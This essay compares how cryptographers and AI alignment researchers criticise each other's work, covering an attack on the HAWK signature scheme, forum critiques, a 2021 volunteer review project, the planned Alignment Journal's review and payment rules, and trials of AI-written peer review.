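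The one-day response is a little misleading because Anthropic had told the designers in June, which gave them at least four weeks to check the attack and decide what to do. Forum critics sometimes share their criticism in advance too, as when Chan and colleagues showed Wentworth a draft. HAWK stands out because its designers accepted the result completely and acted on it, even though nobody could yet break the versions they had wanted people to use.

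### A mailing list with an archive behind it

Cryptographers also argue informally, on public mailing lists such as *pqc-forum*, which is part of NIST's standards process and is where Anthropic announced the HAWK attack. According to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, NIST publishes all relevant official comments on a candidate in full and forwards those from subscribers to the rest of the list.

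The list works like an alignment forum in some ways. Messages appear quickly and may get no answer. Nobody had replied to the HAWK announcement when The Hacker News first checked it.

But the people running the process invite attacks. In a *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Yi-Kai Liu (2025) of NIST encouraged subscribers to try to break the candidates and to find errors in their specifications and security proofs. A critic who succeeds can announce the result quickly on the list, put the evidence on record in a preprint, and submit the paper to a conference for publication credit. People on the alignment forums try to serve all three purposes with one post.

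### How far alignment could copy this

The comparison is seriously limited because alignment agendas seldom make claims precise enough to refute. HAWK's designers had specified exactly how the scheme worked and how much effort an attack should take. Anthropic's program recovers a HAWK-256 key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, then uses it to sign a message. NIST's own reference software checks the signature, so even someone who had never heard of lattices could see that the attack had worked.

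Nate Soares's argument about a sharp left turn has no such test. If a critic says that its comparison with evolution is poor and Soares disagrees, a bystander can't run a program to find out who is right. Wentworth's theorems were precise enough for Chan and colleagues to find gaps in them. But Wentworth, who had no competition entry to withdraw, could accept several of these criticisms and continue, because his agenda rested mainly on intuitions that the theorems didn't capture.

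Checking a criticism can take much longer than producing it, even when everyone agrees on what it claims. This happens in cryptography too. Claude's other result that July was a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack covers seven. The attack needs far too much data to carry out in full, so Anthropic couldn't check it by running it. The model had found the attack in about a week, but two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

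The AES attack has no practical use, but it counts as progress. Researchers have spent years trying to attack more rounds, or the same number faster, so a cryptographer who weakens a cipher without breaking it can show how far they got. Alignment critics have no comparable scale. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie may have made interpretability look much less promising, but nobody can say by how much, so it is hard to credit him for it.

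Cryptographers also have to judge what is worthwhile. HAWK's designers could have repaired their scheme but decided the repaired version wouldn't be worth using. They could settle this quickly because people comparing signature schemes broadly agree on what matters, including security, speed and size. Alignment researchers who disagree about an agenda usually disagree about what future AI systems will be like, and they have no standard measurements to consult.

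Some alignment proposals can be attacked much as cryptographic schemes are. AI debate has defined rules and a clear goal, so Barnes and Christiano could describe a strategy that defeated it, and others could examine that strategy step by step. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues responded as cryptographers might, with a new protocol and a stated assumption. More alignment researchers could invite this kind of attack by stating in advance what result would count against their method.

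Better records, with numbered versions, ready-made citations and a permanent copy of the comments, would be as useful for a vague argument as for a theorem. Even the debate critique, which researchers still discuss, has a lower status than the work that responds to it. Irving and colleagues published their partial solution as a paper, while the critique is still a forum post.

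## Attempts to add formal review

Since 2021, several people have tried to give alignment research something closer to formal peer review. Three volunteers began by reviewing forum posts in depth. Others have since founded a journal that plans to pay its reviewers, and AI conferences have tested how well language models can check papers.

### Three volunteers in 2021

On 16 February 2021, Adam Shimi posted *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, which asked Alignment Forum readers which posts deserved an in-depth review. He admitted that he didn't know how to write a good one. Like many people, he mostly commented on posts close to his own research or wrote down ideas that a post had given him. He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret planned to learn by reviewing many posts and asking authors and readers whether the reviews had helped. They hoped to produce guidelines for an official review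 process. LessWrong's staff supported the project but didn't run it.

Several authors volunteered their own posts, including some that had received little or no feedback. John Wentworth wanted authors to be able to say "come at me bro" once they were confident in an idea, so that readers would trust it more if it survived. He didn't want this to become the default, because people also need to discuss half-formed ideas. He offered five of his posts, including one on abstraction. Lawrence Chan and colleagues wrote a thorough critique of that work two years later.

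Shimi wrote the group's first review, *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*. In the reviewed post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that AI developers suddenly had a trillion times more computing power. He described five ways to use it, such as simulating evolution, and argued that existing techniques would then probably produce AI powerful enough to transform society. Ajeya Cotra had earlier estimated only an even chance that this much computing power would be enough.

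The reviewers found the scenarios worrying, but they thought the post mattered only if developers could soon get a trillion times more computing power, and Kokotajlo hadn't argued that they could. They also admitted they hadn't studied Cotra's report in full, although much of their objection depended on it.

Kokotajlo answered in the comments on the review that he didn't assume this and didn't even believe it. His argument was about probabilities. Suppose someone gives a trillionfold increase a 50% chance of being enough and a millionfold increase a 20% chance. If the scenarios persuade them to raise the first figure to 80%, and they scale up all the smaller increases in proportion, the second figure becomes

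0.20 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.32.

They should then expect transformative AI sooner, even if nobody ever gets a trillion times more computing power.

One reviewer conceded that he had misread a key sentence, but he still didn't see why scenarios that need a trillionfold increase should change anyone's mind about a millionfold one. The discussion then produced a better objection, which used a game with two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if only the second does, and 3 if neither does, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the second coin lands heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and scores of 1 and 2 have a 50% chance each because the second coin doesn't affect the first. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%. In the same way, evidence about a trillionfold increase might have no bearing on a millionfold one. Kokotajlo accepted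 that the answer depends on exactly what the evidence rules out, though he still thought his post should raise most people's estimates for the smaller increases.

One of the organisers of LessWrong's annual review later agreed that the reviewers hadn't described Kokotajlo's post fairly. Their formal review therefore began with a mistake about the main argument, which Kokotajlo corrected in a public reply. The reviewers had wanted to know whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, and the result was discouraging for those who hadn't read the main reference.

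Perret wrote the second review, which covered Abram Demski's agenda for teaching AI systems to follow norms when no human feedback is completely reliable. Demski used language as his main example, since people learn to speak well without a perfect standard to copy. Perret objected that language has no single correct use even in principle, because journalists and novelists follow different norms. He also thought a technical passage near the end belonged in a separate post. Both criticisms were specific enough to act on, and the review was otherwise favourable.

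The second review appeared on 6 June 2021, 110 days after Shimi's request for suggestions. The group doesn't seem to have published a third, though it evidently meant to continue. When someone asked after the first two reviews whether the group got authors' permission before reviewing their posts in public, one of the reviewers replied that they should make a habit of at least notifying authors. The group never explained publicly why it stopped, but the workload may have been the reason, since three unpaid people had to understand each post well enough to agree on a joint verdict.

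### A journal for alignment

In 2023, Seb Farquhar listed the problems that keep alignment researchers away from existing journals. He also described the journal he would like to see, which would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within about a week and return the first reviews within two weeks. One commenter preferred paying people to review work on LessWrong, arguing that a new journal would divide researchers' attention. Another said that a few people had suggested journals or conferences before but had mostly been too busy to start one.

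Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay have started the Alignment Journal. In their plans for it, they say that online publication is extremely fast and that a few papers get deep scrutiny there. But they call the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that all but the most popular work often gets no expert review. They add that universities treat this online reviewing as informal, so the experts who do it generally get nothing for their time.

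Much of this fits the evidence from the forums, where even well-liked posts can go without a comment. The founders are describing a gap that their own project would fill, but they are just as critical of traditional journals and machine-learning conferences. They think the journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature, and that the conferences put too much weight on short-term improvements in what AI can do.

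The Alignment Journal announced its first editors in September 2026 and began inviting selected authors to submit papers. A senior board of eight has authority over all scholarly decisions. It includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, the statistician Tim Rudner, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism. A separate advisory board, which includes Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, gives strategic advice and doesn't normally handle papers.

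This board partly addresses the researcher's fear that one camp would end up judging everyone else's alignment work. Of the six editors named above, only Kosoy and Murfet have biographies in the announcement that link to an Alignment Forum profile. The others could still share assumptions with the authors they publish, but are less likely to have picked up those assumptions from the same forum posts.

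The founders had earlier said the journal would take its first submissions in April at the earliest. In September they planned to open it to everyone in October, but it isn't clear whether they did, or whether the journal has published a paper yet. The evidence on how its methods work comes from an earlier trial at a conference.

### Private discussion, public summary

During review, only the editors will know who the reviewers are, and the discussion will stay private. The founders expect people to be more honest this way, and junior reviewers won't have to fear reprisals. If the journal accepts the paper, it will publish the reviewers' names by default.

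This protects a reviewer who criticises a powerful author, but it makes people accountable mainly for the papers they let through. A reviewer who unfairly blocks a paper stays anonymous. The founders acknowledge this weakness, which traditional journals share. They also plan to announce each paper that passes the editors' first check, so that researchers can volunteer to review it. Readers will then be able to work out which of these papers were never published, but not why.

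The journal will publish a "reviewer abstract" beside the authors' own abstract for each accepted paper. One reviewer will write it, drawing on the whole discussion, to tell potential readers what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who would benefit from reading it. The founders tried this for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on mathematical approaches to alignment. They asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a flaw rather than just call something weak.

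The abstract of one ODYSSEY paper, by Aryeh Brill, states that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The paper calculates how a system with a fixed capacity would best divide it between specialised circuits and general ones. The jump appears when systems of different capacities are compared, though a reader might take it to happen during one system's training. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained that nothing in Brill's model learns, and added that it was still unclear which parameter values are reasonable.

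Readers of *The Hot Mess of AI* needed this kind of explanation but had to look for it in comments and rival posts. A reviewer abstract puts the qualification where people will see it before they read or cite the paper. However, the founders chose the published examples to show the idea at its best. The journal will also write abstracts only for papers it accepts, so a reader who finds a rejected paper on a preprint server won't learn what the reviewers thought was wrong with it.

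Authors can also withdraw a paper if they can't accept its reviewer abstract, and the journal then publishes neither the paper nor the criticism. The founders had worried about such conflicts at ODYSSEY but saw very few.

### What a reviewer would earn

The founders expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. For a paper with p pages, not counting appendices, their suggested starting formula is

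pay = q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a.

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, w is the number of weeks left before a four-week deadline when the review is finished, and a is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 if not.

For a 20-page paper, the basic payment is 100 + 20 × 20 = $500. An ordinary review that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent review that arrives two weeks early earns 2 × 500 + 200 + 300 = $1,500 if the reviewer also writes the abstract. Two reviews at $600 and one at $1,500 would cost $2,700, close to the $3,000 average that the founders consider reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on reviews would add 1.5% to 6%.

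The formula rewards quality much more than speed. On a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $500. A reviewer would have to finish five weeks early to earn the same bonus for speed, which the deadline doesn't allow. The ordinary payment of $600 comes to $75 an hour if the review takes eight hours, a substantial fee compared with the forum prizes.

But someone has to decide which reviews are excellent. If editors do it, they may favour their friends, and reviewers may suspect that they earn more for a positive verdict. The founders raise both problems themselves, and also worry that outside academics will see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people can't accept payment, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, but the founders admit that this is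 a much weaker incentive. The founders are prepared to change or scrap the payments if paying reviewers has bad effects.

ODYSSEY used a simpler scale. A useful review earned $200, an excellent one $400, and a reviewer abstract another $100. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, the total was

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The founders couldn't tell how much of this was due to money rather than the conference deadline. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, and they had no unpaid group for comparison. The trial therefore showed that reviewers would write useful abstracts and that authors would accept them, but not that payment improves reviews. The speed bonus in the new formula applies only to the first report, which had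 arrived on time anyway.

### Which criticism the journal could publish

The journal seeks submissions whose claims would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. These claims can be theorems, formal frameworks, or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The journal explicitly welcomes negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure.

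The journal's editors will reject some work without sending it to reviewers. This includes essays about research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The journal hasn't judged any of the well-known forum critiques, but its published rules suggest how it would treat them.

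| Forum critique | Would it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano on debate | Probably | It gives a precise strategy that defeats a protocol |
| Chan and colleagues on natural abstractions | Probably | It contains formal proofs and shows what they leave open |
| RobertM on the "hot mess" paper | Probably not | Much of it concerns wording and publicity |
| Ségerie on interpretability | Probably not | It surveys a whole field without a central technical result |
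| Soares on about a dozen agendas | Probably not | It relies on a premise it doesn't fully argue for |

The first two would gain the most. In the journal, each would get a DOI, a fixed text and a place on its authors' publication lists. Critics would need to post a preprint first, although the journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the preprint servers don't allow.

The journal could also take over some of the reviewing that colleagues now do privately on each other's drafts. A researcher without well-placed friends would get expert readers by submitting a paper that passes the first check.

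The journal would leave most arguments about worth to the forums. Reviewers will still judge a paper's value, but by whether it is the most valuable thing for "at least some alignment researchers" to read now. A paper on agent foundations could meet this standard even if everyone in interpretability thought the subject hopeless. This is a sensible policy in a divided field because it lets reviewers focus on checking the details, but it also makes acceptance weak evidence that a paper's research agenda is good.

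The fastest criticism would also stay on the forums. The journal's founders aim to publish papers about a month after submission, an ambitious goal they don't expect to meet at first. David Johnston corrected RobertM within about eight days. People are unlikely to send a journal a two-paragraph objection to a company's blog post, and authors will still want somewhere to discuss ideas they haven't worked out.

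The journal also does not yet plan to publish replications of experiments. One founder thinks replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, though the editors could decide otherwise. Independent verification is already rare in alignment research, and neither the forums nor the journal is set up to provide it.

### Evaluation without publication

The Unjournal, which works mainly in economics and policy, separates reviewing from publishing by arranging public evaluations of research that is already available elsewhere. Evaluators give numerical ratings and written comments. Unlike the Alignment Journal, which won't accept a paper that will also appear in another journal, it doesn't require authors to hand over the final version of their work.

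This model could suit forum posts well. An evaluator could assess an influential post on the forum and write the evaluation as a separate, citable document. But the post's author could still edit the text, so the evaluation would have to record which version it covered. The 2021 reviewers attempted something similar without funding or an organisation's support.

The Unjournal's human evaluations also make it possible to test AI reviewers. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a project that starts with 59 papers people have already evaluated. AI models rate each paper, identify its main claims and write a review. A later phase will use papers whose human evaluations aren't public yet, so the models can't have seen them in training.

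Results from 33 to 45 of these papers suggest that the best models agree with human evaluators about as well as the evaluators agree with each other. The sample is small and the result very uncertain. Agreement among people is also a low standard, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed. The Unjournal doesn't use the AI ratings in its evaluations. Its policy encourages evaluators to run AI checks that would be impractical by hand, as long as they disclose them, but discourages using AI for overall ratings.

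### Papers checked by language models

In a survey of AI tools for peer review, the Alignment Journal's founders describe the largest test of AI-written reviews so far. The 2026 AAAI conference gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went through full review. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference generated them all in less than a day.

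In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest difference was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But the AI reviews also contained more technical errors and more nitpicking. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught something people would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed something people would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

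These are opinions, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The AAAI team therefore also tested accuracy by planting errors in 120 accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions. The conference's system, which checks a paper in several stages, caught 21 percentage points more of the errors than a model given a single prompt. That shows the extra stages help, but a language model wrote the errors, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. More recent models would probably do better on both tests.

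The costs differ enormously.

| Type of review | Cost per paper | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI's AI review | Under $1 | Large survey and a test with planted errors |
| Best models in the Unjournal's test | $0.85 to $0.96 | Comparison with a few dozen human evaluations |
| Refine, a commercial AI service | $30 to $50 | Mostly anecdotes |
| Human review at ODYSSEY | About $850 | Organisers' impressions |
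| Human review planned by the Alignment Journal | About $3,000 | None yet |

At these prices, checking every new Alignment Forum post with AI would cost less than the journal plans to spend on a few papers. At $1 each, reviewing all the posts from the forum's first three years would have cost about $2,000. Neglected posts would get at least one review, although their authors would have to separate real problems from trivial or mistaken objections.

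The AAAI respondents' most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly, so the tools seem better suited to criticizing a paper's details than its worth. The Alignment Journal plans to use them to look for faults that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two of the paper. If the checks prove reliable, the journal may send a flagged paper straight back to its authors and ask them to consider the problems before resubmitting it. This would save reviewers' time, but authors would lose time to false alarms.

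Reviewers will also be free to use AI. The journal expects to give them an additional AI report only after they submit their own reviews, so that the AI's list of problems doesn't shape everyone's first impression. It also wants to use language models to find reviewers. Many existing tools are trained on citations to identify related papers, so they can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different words and never cite each other. A language model might find that connection, and reviewers from the other group would be less likely to share the author's blind spots.

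AI can also help reviewers improve their reviews. At ICLR 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 reviews for vague or unprofessional comments and privately sent the reviewers suggestions. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons people preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The same kind of feedback could help forum commenters before they post, especially when they raise an objection the author has already answered.

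Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and a co-author have proposed going further by letting an AI arbitrate between authors and reviewers. The proposal resembles AI debate with the roles reversed, because people argue and a model judges. They reason that following an argument between two informed people is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch, and they tested the idea on a paper that ICLR had rejected. The journal's founders are interested, but expect it to help much more with factual disputes than with disagreements about a paper's importance, which often depend on experience that is hard to put into words.
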